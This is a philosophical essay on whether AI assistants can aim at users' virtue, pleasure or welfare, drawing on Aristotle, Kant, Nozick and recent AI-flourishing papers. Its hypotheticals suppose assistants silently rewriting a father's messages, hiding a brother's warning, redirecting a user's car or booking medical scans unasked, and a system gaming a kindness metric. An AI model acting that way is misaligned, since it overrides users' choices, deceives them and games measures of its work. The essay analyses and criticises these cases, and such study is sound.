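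Wilders and colleagues conclude from the minutes that the dialogue cultivated practical wisdom and strengthened fortitude, by which they mean the resolve to raise ethical concerns under pressure. The study can't support this conclusion. It had seven volunteers, one session and no comparison group, and the method as described doesn't include measuring anyone's character before and after. People may discuss courage thoughtfully without becoming braver. The researchers could have checked a few months later whether the participants had objected to anything at work, and whether colleagues who missed the session had objected just as often. They write that the case serves mainly to illustrate concepts and processes. It does that well, and it also shows that busy professionals will tolerate this kind of questioning for at least one session.

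It also provides no evidence about AI. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) reports that little empirical work has examined how generative AI affects the way people reason about moral questions, because most studies look at whether people changed their decisions or what they thought of the AI. A study of SocrAI would have to examine how people reasoned and then what they did as a result.

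### Guidance that users authorise

Daniel may not want to be questioned at all. He decided in January that he should be more patient, and now he wants help.

This would be what Laukkonen and colleagues call consented guidance, because Daniel set the goal himself. If a company or government had set it for him, it would be technocratic imposition. The distinction depends on who decides, so it allows one person to choose a system that simply follows instructions and another to choose one that promotes their long-term development. Laukkonen and colleagues compare the second kind to a doctor or lawyer, whose clients rely on their superior knowledge but make the final choice.

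Suppose Daniel lets the assistant read his messages to Leo and tells it to replace angry ones with patient ones. He later types something cruel and presses "send", and Leo receives a mild request to call home. Daniel consented to the replacement, but it is doubtful that he chose to send the mild message.

In Book III Aristotle discusses a man who has made himself ill by living badly and disobeying his doctors. The man can't recover just by wishing to, just as someone who has thrown a stone can't call it back. But his illness is voluntary because he could have avoided it, as the thrower could have kept hold of the stone. By the same reasoning, Daniel is partly responsible for the mild message and deserves some credit for what he set up in January. But Aristotle distinguishes what is voluntary from what someone chooses. On Saturday Daniel decided to send an insult, and the software prevented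 him. If Martin, the would-be poisoner, had signed up for the God Machine in advance, he would still have gone home without choosing to spare his partner.

Daniel's consent therefore answers the complaint that someone else has taken over his life, but it doesn't make up for the lack of deliberation on Saturday. Lara likewise didn't think consent was enough in the case of drugs that alter emotions.

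People can choose acts that they arrange in advance. A monthly donation that Nadia set up herself would still be her choice, because she would have settled the amount, the charity and the date. Daniel settled much less. He authorised a goal and left the assistant to work out what patience requires with a particular boy on a particular night. Working that out is the job of practical wisdom. So the broader the goal users hand over, the weaker their claim to have chosen the acts that follow, and the less practice they get in the judgement they hoped to acquire.

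The assistant could also respect Daniel's consent by holding the cruel message for a few minutes and showing it to him beside what he wrote in January. He might still send it. If he deletes it because Leo doesn't deserve it, the choice is his, and the assistant has only helped him remember what he cares about. Laukkonen and colleagues' description of consented guidance fits both versions of the software, so we can't tell from their distinction alone whether the user's acts are virtuous, which they didn't design it to show. It identifies who has the authority to set the goal, and it seems right about that.

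A goal that users set for themselves can also be slightly wrong. Aristotle thought that a good-tempered person gets angry when there is reason to. Greek had no proper name for people who don't get angry enough, so he made up a word for them, which his translator renders as "inirascible." If Leo had driven home drunk, a father who stayed completely calm would be failing him. An assistant that measured Daniel's progress by how seldom he sounded angry would be training him, with his full permission, to stay calm even when he had reason to be angry.

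In March, in the middle of an argument, Daniel tells the assistant to stop interfering. He may have changed his mind about the arrangement, or this may be the impatience he wanted help with. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest training models to resist short-term preferences, when needed, if these conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. They also ask when such resistance would infringe the user's liberty, and don't claim to have an answer. One reasonable compromise would let the assistant ask whether Daniel is sure, but not let it refuse. If it treated every attempt to cancel as a symptom of his impatience, he could never withdraw his consent.

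### What developers publish, and who agreed to it

Most people never tell an assistant what sort of person they want to become, so how it treats them depends largely on its developer. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes its own in a constitution for its model Claude. Laukkonen and colleagues describe both as public documents that the companies revise over time. The Model Spec ranks instructions from the platform, developers and users to settle conflicts between them, and in December 2025 OpenAI added an instruction for models to "love humanity, be curious, be warm". Anthropic's constitution, issued in January 2026, is about eighty pages long and relies more on reasoning about ethics than on banning particular actions.

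Both documents, as described here, cover in detail the character the model should have, which is a separate matter from the character of its users. A warm, curious and honest assistant could write every message Daniel sends to his son, and Daniel would learn nothing about patience. A rule against moralising would spare him lectures but wouldn't stop the assistant from quietly softening what he wrote, which is more paternalistic than a lecture because he has no chance to respond. To protect his growth, a developer would need rules about when the assistant should do something for him and when it should let him try. Warmth may even hinder that growth, if Lara is right that emotional attachment makes users dependent.

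Laukkonen and colleagues want such documents to include specific goals for human flourishing. They ask which aspects of well-being a model should support, and which traditions should shape its default understanding of virtue. These decisions could become technocratic imposition if a company made them alone, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have experimented with asking the public. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public consultations on AI, to have about a thousand demographically representative people draft principles for a model. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of the Model Spec that respondents disagreed with, though it rejected some of their proposals as too risky.

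Public consultation makes the defaults more legitimate, much as voting makes laws more legitimate, but it doesn't mean that each user has consented to them. Daniel wasn't one of the thousand people consulted, and he can't authorise a default he has never heard of. An assistant could get closer to real consent by telling him, the first time it matters, that it has been encouraging him to be patient and asking whether he wants it to continue.

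VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, rely much less on consent. They argue that people can't "outsource" some activities, including reasoning, without giving up part of a good life. In their view, someone who uses AI to help with reasoning should afterwards spend time learning to reason better alone. They also want chatbots to send people back to friends, parents and teachers more often, and they think developers should stop making most or all companionship chatbots, even though many users want them.

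This position is more paternalistic than that of Laukkonen and colleagues, who would let people choose an assistant that merely obeys. It is also closer to Aristotle's. If exercising judgement is part of living well, Daniel loses something by handing it over, even if he does so freely. VanderWeele and Teubner overstate the point, since we all let doctors and accountants reason for us without being worse off. Their claim is more plausible when a father is deciding how to treat his son, because that reasoning is a large part of being a father.

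### Scoring answers and studying users

VanderWeele and Teubner support flourishing benchmarks, which are standard tests of how far an AI system's responses encourage people to live well. They define flourishing broadly, and usually assess it by looking at happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. They expect any such metric to be imperfect but think it would be better than the present lack of guidance. (VanderWeele reports consulting fees from the technology company Gloo.)

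In a single-question test, such as the Flourishing AI Benchmark that Laukkonen and colleagues cite, an evaluator might ask a model what to do about a teenager who came home late, and give a high mark to a reply that recommends listening to him first. Suppose two fathers receive that reply. One pastes it into a message to his son, and does the same with a new reply every weekend for a year. The other reads it, has a bad-tempered but honest conversation with his son, and doesn't need to ask again. The model gets the same score in both cases because the score depends only on its words. Someone would have to observe the fathers at least twice to detect a change in them, and the benchmark doesn't observe them.

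Longer tests don't solve this problem if they still examine only the model. Some newer benchmarks grade the model's moral reasoning instead of its conclusions, which helps show whether its advice is good. But an assistant can reason well for a user who has stopped thinking for himself. A benchmark that rewards complete, balanced answers might even give such an assistant a higher score than SocrAI, which would reply to the question about the teenager by asking what the father thinks.

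Benchmarks can still identify bad advice quickly and cheaply, but researchers have to study users to learn whether an assistant's advice helps them. VanderWeele and Teubner call for such studies, ideally with random assignment.

Laukkonen and colleagues also propose measures that might predict the results of the long-term studies they want, since those studies would be slow. Researchers could ask whether users soon feel more autonomous, competent and connected to other people, or whether they move from impulsive desires to ones they endorse on reflection. The feelings could mislead researchers, because a flattering assistant could make Daniel feel very competent. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, people rated the chatbot's advice as much more convincing than advice from a person, but then gave no more or less than anyone else.

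A better measure is whether the user can later do the task alone, which Laukkonen and colleagues call scaffolded success. They would also count it as success if the user learned to monitor and control the task expertly. That second standard is reasonable for accounting, where it hardly matters who adds up the numbers, but it doesn't carry over to character, because a father who expertly supervises a patient assistant is not being patient himself.

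A trial could recruit several hundred parents who wanted to become more patient and randomly assign them to an assistant that gave verdicts, one that asked questions, one that intervened as they had authorised, or none. After six months, the researchers would turn the assistants off and observe the parents for another two. They should count occasions when a parent was too lenient as well as too harsh, so that they don't mistake mere calm for good temper. They should also be careful about whom they ask, because the short questionnaire that VanderWeele and Teubner recommend relies on self-report for its two questions about character. People can misjudge themselves as badly as Acland and Levy's gym-goers did, so Leo would probably be a better judge than his father of whether his father had changed.

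## Whether virtue is harder to aim at than pleasure or welfare

A developer could avoid many of these difficulties by giving up on making Daniel more patient and building an assistant that only tries to make him happy or give him what he wants. Immanuel Kant thought that people who want to help others should do roughly that. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797), he named two ends that everyone has a duty to pursue: their own perfection and other people's happiness. He held that we can't swap them, because a duty to make oneself happy makes no sense when people want that anyway, and a duty to make someone else perfect would be a contradiction.

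If Kant was right, it is incoherent for designers to aim at their users' virtue, but only difficult for them to aim at their users' happiness.

### Kant on perfection and happiness

Kant holds that a person's perfection consists in being able to set his own ends "according to his own notions of duty". Other people can force him to act in ways that serve an end, but they can't force him to have that end, because he has it only if he makes it his own. If they had a duty to perfect him, it would therefore be a duty to do "something which no other but himself can do".

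This resembles the argument from Aristotle's conditions, except that Kant concludes we shouldn't even adopt the aim. That seems to go too far, since a woman can want her brother to pass his driving test and help him practice, even though she can't take the test for him. Kant may have excluded such cases by definition, since he describes an end as something a person's action produces, and the sister doesn't produce the pass. But that definition also makes other people's happiness a doubtful end, because Kant describes happiness as satisfaction with one's condition, and nobody can be satisfied on someone else's behalf.

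Kant's best defence is that a person can become satisfied just because things go well, whereas he has to set an end himself. This difference makes another person's perfection harder to bring about, but not contradictory to want.

Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, give Kant a milder reading. They think he would let friends help someone improve her character, provided that she starts the process and takes charge of it. They add that a good parent uses various tactics to shape a child's character, but anyone who does this to an adult, even unselfishly, fails to respect her as a rational being.

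That objection applies just as well to someone who uses the same tactics to make an adult happy, and Kant accepts this. He says we can benefit an adult only according to that person's own idea of happiness, and not by "forcing a gift upon him". We may refuse to help with things we think won't make him happy, but we may not replace his plan with ours. (Kant isn't entirely consistent about this. He also praises the "bitter merit" of promoting people's true welfare when they don't recognise it as such.)

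Kant allows one way of looking after other people's virtue. He reasons that remorse hurts, as grief does, so moral well-being is part of happiness. Whether someone deserves to feel remorse is his own business, but we have a duty not to tempt him into acts his conscience will later torment him for. A similar rule for AI would belong to what Laukkonen and colleagues call "negative alignment", the work of preventing AI systems from doing harm. They consider this work necessary but incomplete, whereas Kant thought our only duty regarding other people's characters was to avoid harming them.

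### One visit and three assistants

Clara's father has heart failure and lives alone, two hours away by car. She has booked a weekend at the coast with friends, but her brother writes that their father sounds weak. She asks an AI assistant whether she should visit him instead.

Kant uses a similar case in a footnote. A man is set on some pleasure, realizes that it would mean neglecting a sick father, and gives it up at once, though very reluctantly. Kant says the man proves his freedom "in the highest degree". Aristotle would admire the man less, since he thought a good person enjoys acting well.

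An assistant with a hedonic target aims to give people more pleasure and less suffering. Suppose Clara is choosing between visiting her father and going to the coast. Her visits home are usually tense, and the forecast for the coast is good. If the assistant counts only her feelings, it will probably recommend the coast and a phone call home. If it also counts her father's feelings, it may recommend the visit, because he would be overjoyed to see her.

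An assistant that aims at welfare tries to make people's lives go better for them, and its designers will usually measure this by how well people's preferences are satisfied. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the theory behind that measure as the view that wellbeing is "a matter of getting what you want". Clara wants a rest, wants her father to have company, and doesn't want to regret this weekend later. The assistant looks for a plan that satisfies these preferences as fully as possible.

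An assistant with a perfectionist target aims to make people's lives more excellent, with virtue as a central part of excellence. It would try to help Clara make the decision a kind and honest person would make, and make it for the reasons that person would have.

All three assistants might reply "Go on Saturday", so nobody could tell them apart by reading the chat. The differences would show if each also controlled her messages, bookings and self-driving car, and used them to reach its target without consulting her.

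| Target | What the assistant could bring about without Clara's choice | What would still depend on her |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic | A carefree weekend, by hiding her brother's message | Pleasures that need some effort or attention |
| Welfarist | Company for her father, by hiring a nurse | Her wish to look after him herself |
| Perfectionist | Her arrival at his door, by redirecting the car while she sleeps | A visit that she chooses for his sake |

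The table appears to support Kant. The hedonic assistant gets most of what it aims at, while the perfectionist one only gets Clara to the right address. Until she decides whether to ring the bell, she has shown no more kindness than the person in Aristotle's example whom the wind carries off. But each assistant can achieve some things without her and needs her for others, so the contrast may be less sharp than Kant thought.

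### Whether pleasure can come from outside

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great poem, or loving someone and being loved in return. Anyone who enters stays for life and forgets having entered, so nothing spoils the pleasure. Nozick expected most people to refuse, partly because they want to do things and "not just have the experience of doing them". He took this as a reason to reject hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it.

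People choose to enter Nozick's experience machine, but the pleasure it gives doesn't depend on that choice. If someone connected Clara to it in her sleep, she could enjoy an affectionate afternoon with her father and the warm feeling of having given up the coast for him, without having been kind to anyone. Ordinary software needs more cooperation from its users, since nobody enjoys a joke without listening to it. In principle, though, pleasure can come entirely from outside a person, unlike virtue.

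It is less certain that such pleasure would make her life go better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants refused to enter the machine in one test of Nozick's original story, and 71% in a test of a shorter version. But many of them may have refused only because they preferred the life they already had. When a researcher asked people to imagine that they were already connected, only 13% chose to leave for reality. In another study, 55% of participants chose the machine for a stranger who had already spent half her life in it.

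Some people refused because of their responsibilities to others. One philosopher answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." The encyclopedia treats such answers as breaking the rules of the thought experiment, which concerns only what is good for the person who enters. That is fair, but these people refused for the kind of reason that might lead Clara to go to her father. An assistant that tracked only her pleasure would give that reason no weight.

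Other philosophers accept that happiness is what makes a life go well but attach conditions to it. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen 2008) examines Wayne Sumner's theory that happiness counts only when it is authentic, which requires that the person has the relevant facts and has formed her values freely. Sumner wanted to explain what is wrong with the life of a businessman who dies content, believing his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when all of them are deceiving him. Clara's weekend would have the same defect if the assistant hid her brother's message. It would count as good for her only if she would still judge it good after learning what she had missed. Her happiness would also be inauthentic if the assistant had spent a year teaching her to expect nothing from her family, even if it never lied to her.

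Petersen replies with a case in which a stranger threatens someone with a toy gun. The victim believes the gun is real and is terrified. If experiences that rest on false beliefs don't affect how well a life is going, the terror doesn't make the victim worse off, which is hard to believe. Sumner could require true beliefs for happiness and not for suffering, but he would then have to explain the difference.

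Even if Sumner is right, authenticity requires much less than virtue. It rules out deceiving Clara or reshaping her values, but it doesn't require her to choose anything. If she does visit her father and an old neighbour she loves turns up unexpectedly with a cake, her delight is authentic even though someone else caused it.

### Getting what one wants

A nurse can satisfy Clara's wish that her father have company, even if Clara does nothing, but only Clara can satisfy her wish to look after him herself. If she wants to do it out of love, and not because an assistant made her feel guilty, then a welfarist assistant faces the same obstacle as a perfectionist one. A system that aims to give people what they want has to deal with virtue whenever they want to be good.

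Other people want things that are much easier to provide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a minority would like to enter Nozick's machine, and that their lives would go better inside it if a good life consists in getting what one wants. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) also questions the common view that the machine refutes hedonism but poses no problem for desire-based theories.

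An assistant could also satisfy preferences by changing them. If it persuaded Clara over several months that she doesn't much want to see her father, a weekend at the coast would give her everything she wanted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that if the goal is a user's welfare, the correct objective depends on which changes in preferences are legitimate. Preferences alone can't determine which changes are legitimate, because Clara could get what she wants both before and after the change.

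Designers might sensibly decide that a change is legitimate if she reached it by thinking the matter over with accurate information. But her own deliberation would then be part of a target that had seemed not to need it. A welfarist target is therefore closer to a perfectionist one than it appears in the table, at least when the system is powerful enough to influence what people want.

### The endorsement constraint

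The philosophers Will Kymlicka and Ronald Dworkin defended the endorsement constraint, the claim that nothing improves a person's life unless that person endorses its value. This constraint would limit attempts to promote virtue, pleasure or welfare. Sládeček (2021), in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, quotes Kymlicka's statement that "no life goes better by being led from the outside". Kymlicka was writing about governments, and he thought that a state defeats its own purpose when it steers citizens into activities they see no value in.

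If he was right, the perfectionist assistant couldn't improve Clara's life by getting her to her father's bedside when she saw no value in being there. But virtue would no longer be a special case, because the hedonic assistant also couldn't improve her life by keeping her amused all weekend with videos she considered worthless.

Much depends on what endorsing something involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) uses the example of citizens who have no opinion about the value of art and visit museums because the government gives them a tax break for it. The visits don't benefit them if endorsement means positively affirming the value of museums, but may well benefit them if it is enough that they don't feel alienated from what they are doing.

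Philosophers also disagree about alienation. According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), some test for it by asking whether a person feels engaged by a supposed good, and others by asking whether the good fits the values and pursuits she already has. Some defenders of objective goods say that people benefit from these goods even when alienated from them. Clara might be bored and irritable at her father's bedside and still be sure that she belongs there. The visit would then fit her values without engaging her feelings. Fit with her values seems the better test here, since looking after people is often boring.

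Thomas Hurka, a defender of perfectionism, distinguishes a strong version of the constraint from a weak one. On the strong version, an activity that a person doesn't endorse has no value at all. Hurka calls this absurd, and Sládeček illustrates the point with masterpieces that dissatisfied their authors, such as Kafka's. These examples support Hurka less than they seem to, because the constraint is about lives rather than works. Aristotle observed that the products of an art have their goodness in themselves, so Kafka's novels can be superb even if writing them did nothing for his life.

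The weak version holds only that endorsement makes a valuable activity more valuable. This is much easier to believe, but it doesn't support Kymlicka's conclusion, because an excellent activity that someone doesn't endorse could still be worth more to her than a trivial one she does. So a perfectionist assistant might improve Clara's life by getting her to go, even if she saw little point in it until later.

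Steven Wall, who wrote the Stanford entry, is another critic. He argues that defenders of the constraint generalise too far from examples such as religious worship, which probably does nothing for a person who sees no value in it. Visiting a sick father is somewhat different, because Clara might see no point in going, go anyway, and hear something from him that she would have been sorry to miss.

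Hurka adds that the constraint is a more convincing objection to making people do things than to stopping them. He imagines ten activities ranked from best to worst. A law that bans only the worst lets people use their own judgment to choose among the other nine, so it doesn't force anyone into something they don't value. An assistant could similarly refuse to write Clara's father a message about an invented emergency at work. She could still go, stay away and tell him the truth, or write the lie herself. Refusing would also satisfy Kant's rule against tempting people.

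Dworkin's answer to proposals like Hurka's was that a good life is a skilful response to a challenge, and that other people can't improve the challenge when they have "narrowed, simplified, and bowdlerized" it in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Richard Arneson's criticism of this model as telling. One problem with the model is that some simplifying helps. Sweeping broken glass off a tennis court doesn't make the match less of a challenge, but removing the opponent would. It isn't obvious which of these an assistant does when it declines to write the lie, because resisting an easy excuse may be part of the challenge Clara faces that weekend.

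Timing is also a problem, because people may endorse a change only after they have been pressured into it. Hurka describes a philosopher who knows he should be reading philosophy but can't resist the television until his wife forces or tricks him into reading, and who may be glad afterwards. Arneson likewise argues that pressure can lead people to ways of life they come to endorse. Sládeček accepts such pressure from a wife but not from the police, because people give those close to them a licence they don't give the state. An assistant's licence would have to come from its user's consent, but Daniel's consent didn't turn his rewritten messages into his own choices.

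If endorsing something afterwards is enough, an assistant could force Clara to visit her father and meet the constraint by manipulating her into feeling glad she went. If she must endorse things beforehand, she could never benefit from anything she learns to value only by doing it. Kymlicka and Dworkin therefore need a rule about how people come to endorse things, much like Sumner's rule about how people form their values.

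Even with such a rule, the constraint would be weaker than Aristotle's requirement for virtue. Clara can endorse the value of things she never chose, including the neighbour's cake and the education her parents gave her, but to act virtuously she would have to choose the act herself, for its own sake.

### Goods that don't depend on motive

Perfectionists value other things besides virtue. In *Perfectionism*, Hurka (2021) lists knowledge, moral virtue, aesthetic appreciation and the achievement of difficult goals as goods that perfectionists have traditionally recognised. The broader accounts of flourishing that Laukkonen and colleagues draw on also include physical health. Some of these goods depend much less on a person's motives than virtue does.

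Health is the good that depends least on a person's own choices. A surgeon can repair the heart of an unconscious patient, and the patient is just as healthy as if he had planned the operation himself. *AI Wellbeing* notes that theories that list several objective goods seem to allow something to benefit you even if it leaves you "utterly cold". Staying healthy may take years of good choices, but those choices are a means to health rather than part of it.

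Knowledge requires a little more from the person. Hurka, in the abstract of a 2020 paper listed on PhilPeople, treats knowledge as a compound of belief, justification and truth. An assistant can explain heart failure to Clara, but she has to follow the explanation and have grounds for believing it. Her reason for listening makes no difference. She would know that swollen ankles are a warning sign equally well whether she learned it because she loves her father or because she wants to win an argument with her brother.

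The same abstract describes achievement as intentional pursuit, competence and success. A helicopter can put a sleeping woman on top of a mountain, but to climb it she has to try and be good at climbing. Reaching the summit would still be an achievement if she did it only to annoy a rival. Virtue requires a good motive as well as the intention and, on Aristotle's account, a settled character.

A perfectionist assistant could therefore do a great deal for Clara's family that the argument about virtue doesn't rule out. It could notice that her father has stopped collecting his prescriptions, explain the risk to her, and arrange for a nurse to call. His health and her knowledge would improve whatever her reasons were. The argument would apply only if the assistant also tried to make her kind.

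Other targets can also include goods that depend on a person's own acts. Clara, for example, may care more about being a good daughter than about anything else she wants this weekend. The important distinction is therefore whether a good depends on the person's own acts, not which of the three targets includes it. But virtue is central to the perfectionist target by definition, so designers who adopt that target will encounter such goods more often.

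### Autonomy as part of a good life

Some perfectionists would give a different reason for leaving the decision to Clara. John Stuart Mill held that individuality is an essential part of a good life, and that a person has it when he lives by "his own mode of laying out his existence". Joseph Raz has a similar ideal, which the philosopher Colburn describes as one of "self-creation", in which a person is part author of her own life. If they are right, a perfectionist assistant that took over Clara's decision would damage one of the things it was supposed to promote.

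This protects much more than virtue. Whether Clara spends her savings on a boat or a piano has little to do with her character, but making that choice herself matters a lot to whether her life is her own. As Hurka notes, a perfectionism that counts autonomy as a good tends to favour liberty.

In Raz's version, autonomy requires an adequate range of worthwhile options, and only the autonomous pursuit of good things deserves protection. Removing a worthless option may therefore do no harm. Raz would have little objection to an assistant that refuses to write the lie about work. He could object if it also cancelled the hotel at the coast, since resting with friends is a good way to spend a weekend.

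Wall also doubts Mill's view because, even if individuality is part of a good life, it isn't clear why it should take priority over all the other parts. A ban on some dangerous drug might save many people from ruin while restricting the individuality of only a few. A perfectionist who cares about every part of a good life could support the ban.

Autonomy and virtue therefore limit the assistant in different ways. If autonomy is one good among several, an assistant might trade some of it for something else. It could book Clara's father a scan without asking either of them, judging that his health was worth the loss of autonomy. It can't make Clara kind this way, because if it decides for her, she hasn't made a kind choice. People who value autonomy may accept a system that occasionally overrides users for a large benefit. Someone who only wanted users to choose well would gain nothing by overriding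 them, except perhaps better conditions for later choices.

### What the argument limits

The argument's main step, that nobody can have chosen what somebody else imposed on them, applies to any good that includes the person's own choice. Achievement is such a good, and so is friendship. If an assistant wrote all of Clara's messages to a friend, the correspondence might last for years without Clara being much of a friend. Aristotle's conditions do single out virtue, because few other goods require the right motive. Kant would be right to set perfection apart if the whole argument applied only to virtue, but his stronger claim about contradiction would be wrong even then.

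Choice and endorsement are separate requirements, though it is closer to the truth to say that the argument applies to every good that includes either one. A good that requires only a person's endorsement can come from somebody else, as long as nobody tricks her into endorsing it, but a good that requires her choice can't. The endorsement constraint is the view that nothing improves a person's life unless she endorses it. If it is true, it also limits an AI system that aims at pleasure or welfare, but on different grounds and less strictly.

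Many perfectionists would say that the argument rules out some means of promoting virtue but not the aim itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts Kant's point that we can't compel other people to develop all their capacities or form valuable relationships, but it holds that we can often promote their good indirectly by improving the conditions in which they live. For example, a government that cares about friendship would do harm by assigning people friends, but it could shorten the working week. The entry also considers a view on which perfectionist ends are most fully achieved if no official accepts perfectionism. Similarly, an AI company that wants its users to be good might therefore build an assistant that gives accurate answers and never mentions virtue.

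This seems right about aims. Kant's argument shows that nobody can set another person's ends, which is compatible with hoping that she will set good ones and making it easier for her to do so. But the restriction on means doesn't apply equally to everything a designer might aim at. Redirecting Clara's car won't make her kind, though it is quite a good way to get company for her father. The most defensible conclusion is that when a good requires a person's own choice, nobody can produce it by bypassing that choice, but anyone may aim at it by other means.

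Virtue is still harder to aim at in practice, because it is so hard to detect. Kant thought that people can't be certain of the purity of their own motives "even in one single action". He suspected that many people who have led blameless lives were only lucky enough to escape temptation. Pleasure is hard to measure too, but Clara can at least say whether she is enjoying herself. A developer who wanted to measure her kindness would probably count her visits, and a system trained to increase that number might well do so by redirecting her car.

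A perfectionist target can therefore be coherent and still be dangerous to give to a powerful system. Laukkonen and colleagues try to reduce the danger by letting users decide what counts as flourishing for them, and they warn against treating well-being as "a single objective to maximize". This precaution would also help with a system that aims at pleasure. Of virtue, pleasure and welfare, pleasure is the easiest to supply without anyone's choice, so such a system could bypass its users and still fully achieve its aim. A system that aimed at virtue would fail to produce it if it bypassed them.

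The argument about virtue gives no reason to object to such a hedonic system, but that doesn't make the system safe or right. If the assistant hides Clara's brother's message from her, she has a lovely weekend by the sea while her father is alone and getting weaker. The objections are that she was entitled to the message, that her father needed somebody, and that manipulating people is no better when it makes them happy than when it makes them good. Developers who choose a hedonic target would have to protect against these wrongs separately, because a system can give people pleasure without letting them know what is going on.
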